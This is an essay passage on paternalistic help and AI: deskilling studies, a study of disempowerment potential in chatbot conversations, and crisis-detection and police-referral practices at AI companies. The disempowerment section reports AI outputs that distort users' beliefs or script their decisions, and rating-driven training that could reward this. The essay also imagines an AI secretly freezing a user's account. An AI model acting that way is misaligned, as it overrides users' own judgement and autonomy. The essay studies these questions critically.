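Helpers tend to choose more restrictive help for others than they would want for themselves. In Behavioral Scientist's *The Paradox of Helping*, a psychologist describes research with Adam Waytz and Nicholas Epley on what they call paternalistic and agentic aid. Giving a hungry person a sandwich is paternalistic because they can do little with it except eat it, while giving them cash is agentic because they can choose what to buy, including sweets or cigarettes. After reviewing hundreds of studies, the researchers concluded that recipients generally prefer agentic aid and givers prefer paternalistic aid. Recipients are more likely to resent paternalistic aid and less likely to accept it, sometimes to their own detriment.

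The researchers asked almost 300 employees of large organisations to consider six workplace policies, each in a strict and a lenient version. For example, an employer could require a dress code or suggest one. Each participant chose the version they thought would work best for themselves, for an average employee in another division, or for an average middle-school pupil. Participants chose the strict version 28 per cent of the time for themselves, 38 per cent for the other employee and 65 per cent for the child.

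The gap between 28 and 38 per cent is not large, and the choices were hypothetical. But the employees are also one another's colleagues, so the two figures can hardly both be right about the same workforce. The people who decide how readily an AI should step in will be choosing for strangers, and if they resemble these employees, they will make it somewhat stricter than they would want for themselves. An AI with good evidence about each person need not share this bias, though it could learn it from people's opinions about when others need help.

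Opinions about recipients also affected the kind of aid people gave. The researchers told more than 500 donors about recipients in Kenya and Uganda, describing some recipients as "smart and ambitious" to half the donors and as "illiterate and resigned" to the other half. Both groups gave about the same amount, but donors who heard "smart and ambitious" were more likely to choose a charity that hands out cash. Sceptics of such charities often ask whether recipients will spend the money on drink. GiveDirectly, one of these charities, says recipients spend no more on alcohol and similar goods than they did before.

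The kind of help people receive can also change how others see them. In another experiment, 200 people read about identical refugee families. Some read that the United Nations refugee agency had given the families cash, and others that it had bought food and shelter for them. The second group thought the refugees had less self-control. This bears on liberty more directly than hurt feelings do, because it concerns how others regard a person. If neighbours knew that an AI had taken charge of a man's bank account, they might conclude that he needed it to, and be readier to overrule him themselves.

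People's views of their own self-control also change. The researchers questioned nearly 200 Americans, some before Thanksgiving dinner and some after it. Those who had just eaten rated their self-control lower and thought that restrictive policies, such as removing desserts from restaurants, would work better for them. Similarly, a man who has just been swindled might give an AI more power over his account than he would have a month earlier or later, which is a good reason to let him change the instruction.

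### Doing the work alone afterwards

People usually ask for an AI assistant's help and can stop asking, but that help may change what they are able or willing to do without it. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the first, everyone worked through 15 fraction problems of increasing difficulty. The researchers gave one group an AI assistant for the first 12, then removed it without warning. They had given the assistant each problem and its solution in advance, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the correct answer.

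People who had used AI solved 57 per cent of the last three problems, compared with 74 per cent for those who had worked alone throughout. They also skipped more problems, 20 per cent compared with 11, although a wrong answer carried no penalty. But the comparison was not quite fair, because Liu and colleagues had excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and weak students in the AI group could reach three by copying the AI's answers. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people who worked alone but only 6 of the 191 who had AI.

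The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone on easy fractions before the AI appeared. Among the 585 people left in the analysis, the AI group solved 71 per cent of the problems and the others 77 per cent, a gap of 6 percentage points, down from 17 in the first experiment. The AI group skipped 10 per cent of the problems and the others 7 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The third experiment used reading comprehension, and Liu and colleagues report a similar pattern. AI help probably made people a little worse at working alone straight afterwards, but the evidence that it made them give up is weaker.

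In Buchanan's Samaritan's dilemma, the recipient makes less effort because he knows that help is coming. The people who skipped fraction problems after the AI was taken away had no such reason, because nobody was going to solve the problems for them. Perhaps they had got out of the habit of struggling, or were simply annoyed. Either would be closer to Mill's worry than to Buchanan's, though a session of 10 to 15 minutes is a very short time to weaken anybody's powers.

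How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65 per cent of the problems on their own. Those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as the people who never had AI. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and the few who said they had ignored it solved 89 per cent, well above the group without AI. The people who asked for answers may therefore also have differed from the others to begin with.

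In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) found a similar pattern among people learning a skill for work. They gave 52 experienced programmers two tasks using Trio, a software library none of them knew. Half could consult an AI assistant based on GPT-4o, an older model but one that could write all the code for them. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The programmers who had used AI scored about four points lower on average, and they had not finished the tasks significantly faster.

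The researchers watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups by how they had worked.

| What the programmer did | People | Average quiz score | Average time on the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the rest | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had the AI find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
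| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had the AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

The groups are tiny, and nobody assigned people to them. Still, the difference between the first and last rows is suggestive, since both sets of programmers let the AI write the code. Shen and Tamkin think people without AI learned more partly because of the mistakes they made. The typical programmer in that group ran into three errors and the typical AI user only one, and the largest gap on the quiz was in questions about finding bugs. An AI that caught every error before it caused trouble would take away that chance to learn.

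Some AI users later said that they had been lazy, or wished they had paid more attention. People also found it hard to avoid using the AI. In two early trials on a different recruitment site, about 35 and then 25 per cent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, even after the researchers had tightened the instructions. They may just have wanted to finish and get paid. But a helper that was always present would be at least as tempting, and people who meant to do something unaided might use it once they got bored.

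In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), a survey of software developers, respondents reported less control over the design of their code when they worked with AI, and said they more often lost track of what the code was supposed to do. They did not report solving fewer hard problems on their own or fixing fewer bugs. The survey recorded impressions and did not test performance, but a developer who no longer follows her own program has lost some control over it, even if it runs perfectly.

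The developers also said they read documentation, searched forums and talked through problems with peers less often. People would turn to these sources of help if the AI became expensive or unreliable. A forum that nobody visits soon stops having answers, so when many people willingly rely on the AI, someone who wants to stop using it could have fewer alternatives.

### Polyps in Poland and Norway

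*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers a longer period than the hour of programming. It follows doctors at four Polish clinics that began using AI in late 2021 to help find polyps. After that, the date of an examination determined whether the AI was on. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after. They measured how often the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

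The rate at which the doctors found adenomas fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. Each of the 19 doctors had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. If the AI caused the fall, about six patients in every hundred left the clinic with an adenoma that the same doctors would once have found.

AI may not have caused the fall. The patients in the second period were slightly younger, although the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Venet Osmani, an AI researcher quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), pointed out that the clinics' colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI, so the doctors may have been busier. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that seasonal changes could explain the result. Its search found no other direct evidence that using AI makes clinicians worse when they work without it.

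A later Norwegian trial did not find the effect (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and measured how often they found a polyp at least five millimetres across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After the AI was gone |
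|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 1,000 colonoscopies or fewer | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, neither group performed significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 colonoscopies or fewer in the last phase, so that group's result is uncertain. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, even reported that training with AI improved trainees' later work, but they compared only six doctors.

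The Norwegian trial followed each doctor for longer, so it deserves somewhat more weight on whether the skill disappears. But the two studies did not test quite the same thing, because the Norwegian doctors lost the AI altogether, whereas the Polish doctors still had it on other days. A doctor who expects to have the AI again soon may look less carefully without it, even if their skill hasn't declined.

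Whether doctors lose skill by using the AI matters for their patients' health, and also for a clinic's liberty to stop using it. If doctors really do find fewer adenomas without the AI, a clinic could leave its supplier only by putting patients at risk, so the supplier could demand terms that are worse for the clinic. If the Norwegian result holds generally, the clinic could stop using the AI and be much as it was before.

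### What people let a chatbot decide

Not every lost skill matters in this way. People who have satellite navigation but can no longer navigate by the stars are not disempowered, according to *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's view, an AI disempowers someone in a given situation if it gives them false beliefs, leads them to value judgements that are not really theirs, or leads them to act against their own values. Deferring to an AI counts as disempowerment only if it has one of these results.

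They looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect users' privacy, they used AI models to rate the conversations and compared a sample of the ratings with human ones. They mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, because a transcript seldom shows what a person truly values or what they did next.

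Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, in which the AI might badly distort someone's view of reality, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations a day. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8 per cent, than in those about software, at under 1 per cent.

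In one group of conversations, people had the AI write their romantic messages word for word. It chose the emojis and told them to wait three or four hours before sending, and they came back for the next message 50 or 100 times. In another group, people called the AI "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. Some users who had sent messages drafted by the AI later regretted it and said "it wasn't me". Clear signs that someone had acted against their values appeared in only 0.018 per cent of conversations, and signs that someone had acted on a distorted belief appeared in 0.048 per cent. Both figures are probably too low, since a person who regrets following a chatbot's advice may never tell it.

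This evidence is more relevant to liberty than any quiz score. A man who sends scripted messages to a woman he hopes to marry may end up marrying her, but the outcome will depend less on him. Yudkowsky would call that a loss of control, even though nobody obstructed the man and he asked for every line.

The measure would miss domination, though. Sharma and colleagues say that even a prisoner can be empowered within his situation, if he understands it and acts on his own values. By that standard, an AI that held unchecked power over a town but told everyone the truth and never led them to act against their values would disempower nobody. So a low rate of disempowerment would be a good sign about how an AI behaves, but little evidence of how much power its owner has.

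More troublingly, users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment than to conversations in general. Among the conversations that users chose to rate, such conversations also seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell why, and the mix of people leaving ratings may have changed.

AI companies have long used ratings like these in training, which could teach a model to take over decisions because people like it in the moment. Competition might not prevent this. Taylor expects recipients to leave a giver who treats them badly, but these users were pleased. A service that told the man to write his own love letters might lose him to one that did not. People may also sincerely want to defer, as Sharma and colleagues recognise, but a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation cannot show whether they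 will later regret that choice.

### Five days in hospital

Help most clearly limits liberty when it is forced. A person in a locked ward is less free whether or not they get better. Defenders of forced care usually accept this and argue that the care prevents something worse. *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) tests this claim in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. An emergency department doctor there can have a patient held for up to five days if mental illness makes the patient a danger to themselves or others.

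Comparing the patients whom doctors held with those they released would be misleading, because doctors try to hold the ones in most danger. Emanuel and colleagues instead relied on the fact that patients generally see whichever doctor is free next, and that some doctors are much stricter than others. Lenient doctors held about 64 per cent of the people they examined, and strict ones about 93 per cent. If each kind of doctor saw 1,000 similar patients, the strict doctors would hold about 290 more. If three more of the strict doctors' patients also died, that would be about one extra death for every hundred extra people held. The researchers applied this reasoning to 16,630 first-time evaluations of adults under 65, comparing patients who came to the same hospital at similar times.

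The method measures the effect only on people whom some doctors would hold and others would release, an estimated 43 per cent of the total. For them, forced hospitalisation nearly doubled the harms it was supposed to prevent. It raised the number who died by suicide or overdose within three months from about 11 to 21 in 1,000, and the number charged with a violent crime from about 33 to 59.

The researchers found signs that hospitalisation had disrupted people's lives. More than half of those examined had held a job in the previous year. In borderline cases, hospitalisation reduced employment and earnings, and more of the patients who had not recently used a homeless shelter ended up in one. It did not noticeably change whether patients continued with treatment afterwards.

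The paper's findings are preliminary and come from a single county, where doctors may have become unusually cautious after a man with a history of forced hospitalisation shot several people at a psychiatric hospital in 2012. The findings cannot show what happens to patients whom every doctor would hold, and those patients may well benefit. The paper also largely leaves aside the ethics of forced care. A republican could object to the doctors' power even if it saved lives, and someone who thought the patients incapable of choosing could accept that power in principle and ask for better hospitals.

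The result counts more against the idea that a short interference does little harm. Feinberg allowed the state to step in temporarily to find out whether a person was acting voluntarily, but even five days in hospital can be long enough to lose a job, and the job may have been helping to keep the person alive. An AI could set off the same process by alerting relatives or the police about a user in crisis. In Allegheny County, nearly half the referrals came from friends and family, and more than a fifth from the police.

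An AI might predict better than a tired doctor which patients would benefit from being held, but it would need evidence about what happens to similar people who aren't held. Emanuel and colleagues had that evidence because the 424 doctors they studied differed in how readily they held patients. If copies of one model made every decision in the same way, researchers could no longer compare strict doctors with lenient ones. They would need another test, such as releasing some borderline patients at random, to find out whether holding people was causing deaths.

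## How AI services now intervene when a user seems to be in danger

The doctors in Allegheny County examined each patient before deciding whether to hold them, but the staff of an AI company see only what a person has typed, and that person may not know that anyone will read it. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) estimates, from figures OpenAI released in autumn 2025, that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with the company's chatbot. OpenAI and its rivals have therefore had to decide when to tell someone else, whom to tell, and whether to ask the user first.

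According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company was not then referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy, though it might refer threats against other people. It was considering an opt-in feature that would contact a friend on a user's behalf. The next month it introduced protections for teenagers, including alerts to their parents. heise online's *ChatGPT introduces optional trusted contact for mental health crises* explains that these followed a lawsuit by the parents of a 16-year-old who had taken his own life. OpenAI introduced the opt-in feature for adults in May 2026.

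### A friend named in advance

OpenAI calls the feature Trusted Contact and describes how it works in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) and on its current help page, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*.

1. The user nominates one adult, such as a friend or relative, in the settings.
2. That person receives an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept it. The feature does nothing until they do.
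3. Automated systems look for signs that the user is talking about suicide in a way that suggests serious danger.
4. If the systems find such signs, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch first and suggests ways to start the conversation.
5. A small team of trained people reviews what the user wrote. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
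6. If the reviewers think the danger may be serious, the contact gets a short notice by email, text or app. It gives the general reason for concern and asks them to check in, but includes no transcript or details of the chat.
7. The user can change or remove the contact at any time, and the contact can withdraw.

The warning in the fourth step helps protect the user's liberty. OpenAI promises that unless it warns the user, no reviewer will read the conversation for this purpose and the contact will not be notified. Kant's secret benefactor could not give such a warning and remain secret. A user who sees the warning can call her sister herself, or explain that she was writing a short story. She could presumably also remove her sister as a contact, though OpenAI does not explain whether that would stop a notice already under review.

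Trusted Contact resembles the drinker's arrangement of giving a friend the key to his cabinet. The user decides while calm what should happen in a crisis, and can change her mind later. But the drinker set the whole rule, including the day's notice, whereas the ChatGPT user only chooses the person. OpenAI decides what counts as serious danger. In May it described the trigger as talk of self-harm, but the help page now describes it as talk of suicide. Someone who signed up because she was afraid of hurting herself, but had no wish to die, may now have less protection than she expected.

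The user also consents only to the notice, not to what her contact does after reading it. According to the sample notice on the help page, the contact is not responsible for keeping the user safe, but should call the emergency services if worried about immediate danger. A frightened brother might call them straight away. The user has some control over this because she chose him and could tell him beforehand what she would want, as OpenAI recommends. A woman with a controlling husband has less, because he might press her into naming him. She then couldn't add her sister, since each account can have only one contact.

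### People who never named anyone

In September 2026, a reporter for NPR looked into how people find out about Trusted Contact. ChatGPT had never mentioned the feature to her, her editor or several other users she asked. When a colleague opened a new account, the app asked her to choose a voice but did not mention Trusted Contact. When asked about it, the chatbot suggested a mix-up with another app and acknowledged the feature only after the reporter insisted. It added, correctly, that the feature "only works if it's set up in advance".

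OpenAI told NPR that adoption had been good but gave no figures. It said the feature did not yet work in voice conversations, and that ChatGPT may suggest it to people who type that they are in distress. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, thought it would be better to offer it to everyone before any emergency. In focus groups, people who had lived with suicidal thoughts told the psychologist Ursula Whiteside that they wanted to choose someone while they were thinking clearly.

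Help that requires prior consent cannot reach people who never gave it, including some who may need help most. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic in Alabama, told NPR that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden on others. Someone who believes this and has never told anyone how he feels may not want to nominate a friend to look out for him.

Some people without a contact have considered the feature and declined it, while others, like NPR's reporter before she began her story, have never heard of it. A company could ask everyone who opens an account to name someone or decline, much as a doctor's receptionist asks for an emergency contact. This would override nobody, and it would come closer to the duty that European lawyers place on a helper to discover a person's wishes. The company could ask again after a year in case people had changed their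 minds.

Asking users in advance whether they want anyone to intervene would reduce the problem but not remove it. A man who declined in January might be glad in June if somebody ignored his answer. He might also be furious, though many people would still consider that a good result if he was alive. Trusted Contact respects his refusal, while other services do not ask.

### Help without asking

Facebook began looking for suicidal users well before chatbots became popular. *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* (Rosen, 2017) describes how the company used pattern recognition to find posts and live videos in which someone might be expressing thoughts of suicide. In one month this led to more than 100 "wellness checks", in which police or other responders visit a person to see whether they are safe.

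*How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention* (Card, 2018) explains how Facebook's system decided which posts staff should see. It scored the words of the post and the comments below it separately. Comments like "Tell me where you are" tended to be responses to something more urgent than comments like "Call anytime". The system then combined these scores with the day and the hour, because experts regard Sundays and the early morning as riskier. Staff read each flagged post. Most people judged to be at risk saw a helpline number or a suggestion to contact a friend, and in serious cases Facebook could call the local authorities.

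By late 2018, Facebook's system had produced about 3,500 reports to emergency responders in a year, according to MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk* (2018). Meta, Facebook's parent company, made more than 19,000 referrals worldwide in 2025, according to its *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026). The two figures are not quite comparable because the earlier one left out cases that other users had reported. Meta is now building the same ability for conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI, and will apply it to adults as well as teenagers.

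This is a bigger step than it may appear. People who post on Facebook expect friends to read their posts, and some hope a friend will respond, but a person may write to a chatbot because no friend will see it. Meta's users do not nominate anyone to be contacted, and the person who comes to the door may be a police officer they have never met.

Such visits can save lives. OECD's *Meta AI Suicide Alert Enables Police to Prevent Suicide in Meerut* (2026) describes how Meta flagged an Instagram post and police in the Indian city of Meerut reached the person in time. Anyone who opposes all unrequested rescue has to accept that this person might have died without it. But one success is not enough to establish how often such visits help. Meta publishes the number of referrals, but that is not enough to determine how many of the 19,000 people were in danger, were grateful, or were hospitalized against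 their will. The Pennsylvania findings on forced care are a good reason to want those figures.

Telephone crisis lines have disagreed for years about whether to send help without a caller's consent. The 988 Lifeline, the main crisis line in the United States, expects its counsellors to work with callers on a safety plan and to try the least intrusive help first. If a caller is in immediate danger and will not agree to any plan, the counsellor may send emergency services. Trans Lifeline, which is run by and for transgender people, calls emergency services only if the caller wants it to. Its supporters argue that many callers have good reason to fear the police and would hang up, or never call, if they thought the police might come.

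Either policy is defensible, and callers benefit from having both kinds of crisis line. Someone terrified of a locked ward can ring a line that will not send anyone, and someone who fears what she might do can ring one that will. This only works if callers know the policies beforehand, and it would stop working if one system listened to every call and applied its own rule to all of them.

### Eight million alerts

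At first, Facebook's system flagged so many harmless posts that reviewers could not use it. Engineers had to train it to distinguish real danger from remarks such as "I have so much homework I want to kill myself", which are usually harmless. Card says the breakthrough came when they trained it on posts that users had reported but reviewers had judged to be safe. Because people had found these posts confusing, they were more useful for training than millions of posts on unrelated subjects such as football.

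Better training helps, but even a very good detector raises mostly false alarms when its target is rare. Suppose a chatbot has 800 million weekly users, a little below the more than 900 million that OpenAI reported for ChatGPT in February 2026, and one user in 10,000 is in real danger in a given week. The detector has a sensitivity of 95 per cent, so it flags 95 of every 100 people in danger. Its specificity is 99 per cent, so it does not flag 99 of every 100 people who are not in danger.

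| | In danger | Not in danger | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 76,000 | 7,999,200 | 8,075,200 |
| Not flagged | 4,000 | 791,920,800 | 791,924,800 |
| Total | 80,000 | 799,920,000 | 800,000,000 |

Of roughly 8 million people flagged, 76,000 are in danger, or about one in 106. Almost everyone the detector examines is safe, so even its small error rate leads it to wrongly flag millions of people. For half the alerts to be right, it could wrongly flag only about one safe person in 10,500.

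Human reviewers would remove many of the false alarms. At five minutes for each flagged person, they would need about 673,000 hours a week, the full-time work of some 19,000 people. Suppose they recognise 90 per cent of the flagged people who are in danger and wrongly pass on only 2 per cent of those who are not. They would then send notices about 68,400 people in danger and 159,984 who were safe. Three notices in ten would be right, compared with one in 106 without review. But strangers would have read the private conversations of nearly 8 million people who were never in danger.

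How many false alarms are tolerable depends on what each one leads to. If ChatGPT shows a helpline number to someone who does not need it, the person loses a few seconds. A mistaken text to a friend could lead to an awkward phone call. A mistaken visit from the police can frighten people, and Van Dort, in *Closing the Reporting Gap*, warns that it can turn into a confrontation in which someone gets hurt. So a company could reasonably show helpline numbers on weak evidence but require very strong evidence before calling the police. Meta alerts parents who supervise their teenager's account when a reviewer cannot tell what the teenager meant, and accepts that some of these alerts will be mistaken.

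The detector has to check every user, including the 99.99 per cent who are safe, because nobody knows beforehand who is in danger. It may also need information from their earlier chats. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about worrying things a user wrote earlier, which ChatGPT can consult in later chats. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only where there is a serious concern. In OpenAI's own tests, the summaries scored an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some presumably contained errors. A user who described a friend's overdose might find ChatGPT unusually cautious a week later without knowing why.

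People who know that someone may be reading are likely to write differently, like the man who hid his search for an engagement ring from advertisers. Some will say less about how bad they feel. A person who had been using the chatbot to get through the night might lose that outlet and also go undetected, because their messages would no longer show that they were in danger.

Prior consent could limit who is monitored as well as who is helped. If 5 per cent of users in the invented example opted in and the detector examined only their conversations, it would flag about 404,000 people a week instead of 8 million. The share of correct alerts would still be about 1 per cent. If those in danger opted in at the same rate as everyone else, the detector would find only 3,800 of them, out of 80,000. Trusted Contact does not restrict monitoring in this way. Users choose whether a friend may hear about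 a crisis, but OpenAI also scans conversations for threats of violence, whether or not they have opted in to anything.

### Threats against other people

When someone threatens others, their consent matters much less, and no one needs it to warn the potential victims. But companies find such people with much the same methods they use to find users in despair, and one case has changed how readily they call the police.

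In February 2026, a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025, after its automated system flagged conversations about gun violence and, as Van Dort recounts, about a dozen employees reviewed them, but it did not tell the police. O'Leary (2026), a vice-president at OpenAI, explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister that the reviewers had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI required before reporting a user to the police. She wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user planning violence may never mention the target, the means and the time, and that it would have reported the account under the new criteria.

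*OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison but plans to report regularly from early 2027. Lawsuits may push the number up, because a company that expects to be sued for failing to report a user has a strong incentive to make unnecessary reports. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes claims that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled advice to alert police about the Tumbler Ridge shooter, which the company denies. *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Moon, 2026) reports that the province has also sued the company for failing to notify the authorities.

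Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, objected to this pressure soon after the shooting. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist (2026) argues that low reporting thresholds would encourage companies to watch users more closely and expose innocent people to police investigations. He sees no natural stopping point, since nearly everything people write now passes through some company's computers. He told BetaKit, in *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, that few people would want Google to monitor their emails and report on them, and he sees little difference between an email and a chat. He would start by requiring companies to publish their standards and, each year, the number of people they report.

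A Florida case from October 2026 supports his point about what people expect. Anthropic's monitoring software flagged a woman's conversations with Claude about shooting up a sheriff's office, an employee judged the threat credible, and the company informed the police, who arrested her. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) adds that she told them she had used Claude like a "diary". This account comes from the arrest report, and Anthropic had not confirmed the case, according to Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026). If the report is accurate, the company may well have been right to call. But people write things in diaries that they would never do, and a reviewer who doesn't know the writer has to guess whether a threat is serious.

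### What developers tell their models

Anthropic and OpenAI also write rules for how their models should treat people. Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. Under it, Claude should care about people's long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic, and respect their right to make decisions about their own lives. If someone wants help with something legal that endangers only themselves, Claude should generally lean towards letting them choose. It should always be willing to point people to emergency services when a life is at risk. The constitution also distinguishes between avoiding causing harm and stepping in to prevent harm that nobody asked Claude to address, and it places many limits on stepping in.

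OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) sums up the Model Spec's principles as "maximizing helpfulness and user freedom" while using sensible defaults to reduce the risk of harm. Versions from late 2025 rank OpenAI's instructions above those of businesses that build on its models, and those businesses' instructions above the user's. They also tell the model not to appoint itself an enforcer of law or morality.

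The two documents differ more in method than in result. Anthropic mostly gives Claude reasons and asks it to weigh them, whereas OpenAI relies more on who has the authority to decide. An assistant that followed either document would probably tell the man with the savings plainly that the account looked like a swindler's, and perhaps refuse to help write the payment instruction, but it would not secretly freeze his money. Mill could accept that, though Asimov's robots could not have followed either document.

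Both companies ask their models to be more restrained than an always-present rescuer would be, but the restraint applies only to the model. In Florida, if the arrest report is right, separate software flagged the conversation and an employee decided to call the police. Claude could have followed its constitution throughout. A user who reads that the assistant will respect her autonomy may not realise that the company can still act in other ways on what she tells the assistant.

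### Rules that the company can rewrite

AI companies write their own rules for intervening and can change them without users' agreement. In August 2025 OpenAI said only that it was "currently" not referring self-harm cases to the police. It has since loosened its criteria for reporting threats to others and reworded the trigger for Trusted Contact. Meta applied its suicide detection to posts for years before deciding to extend it to chats. Anthropic says in its constitution that it expects to revise the document. Some of these changes were probably improvements, and a company that refused to learn from Tumbler Ridge would be hard to defend.

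By Pettit's 2012 definition, this leaves users dominated even where the present rules suit them, because they do not set those rules. Publishing the rules helps, since users can see when a company breaks them and journalists can ask why they have changed. Geist's yearly figures would make that easier. But knowing the rules does not enable users to stop a company from changing them.

A setting that users control would give them more protection. The option to remove a trusted contact is one such setting, although OpenAI could redesign or abolish it. The option would be more secure if any new terms applied only to people who had accepted them, and if outside auditors could check that nobody received a notice after a user had turned the feature off. A stricter design would run the detector on the user's own phone and let it message the trusted contact directly, so that the company never saw the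 conversation. This would address most of the worry about monitoring, but it would also remove the human reviewers. With a detector like the one in the invented example, only about one message in 106 would then be about someone who was really in danger. The phone could reduce false alarms by giving the user ten minutes to cancel the message, though a person in danger might cancel it too.

Van Dort explains that American law currently lets a provider disclose a user's messages if the provider believes in good faith that someone faces death or serious injury, but does not require it to. She thinks this leaves people dependent on providers' "whims". The European Union's Digital Services Act does require large platforms to inform the authorities promptly about serious threats to life or safety. Van Dort proposes that American companies send such threats to a central tipline, where independent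 experts would decide whether to involve the police.

Laws have both restricted and required intervention. According to Digital Trends, Facebook left out the European Union when it introduced suicide detection in other countries, because of privacy laws. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy notes that California's Companion Chatbots Act, in force since January 2026, requires AI companies to have safety protocols and refer minors in crisis to help, and lets families sue. A law that required companies to report every suicidal adult to the police would take away the companies' discretion without making those adults any freer to refuse help. For people who endanger only themselves, a republican would do better to ask for a law that required prior consent except in listed cases.

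Such a law need not require companies to watch everyone. Van Dort's model is the American law on images of child abuse, which requires providers to report the images they find but not to search for them. Following that model would limit what the state could demand, but companies could still choose to search. Only a privacy law could prevent that, and some people in danger would then go unnoticed.

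A user's last protection is that she can stop using a service. If she dislikes OpenAI's rules, she can compare them with a rival's, but switching might gain her very little, because OpenAI and Meta both scan for people in danger and can call the authorities, and Anthropic appears to do the same for threats. If she had the money and knew how, she could run a model on her own computer, where no company would see what she wrote. For most people, the realistic alternative is to tell a person instead. Many people in Whiteside's support groups have someone to tell and use chatbots only occasionally, so they could give up chatbots fairly easily. Someone who confides only in a chatbot would find it much harder to leave, and would also have the most to lose if the rules changed.
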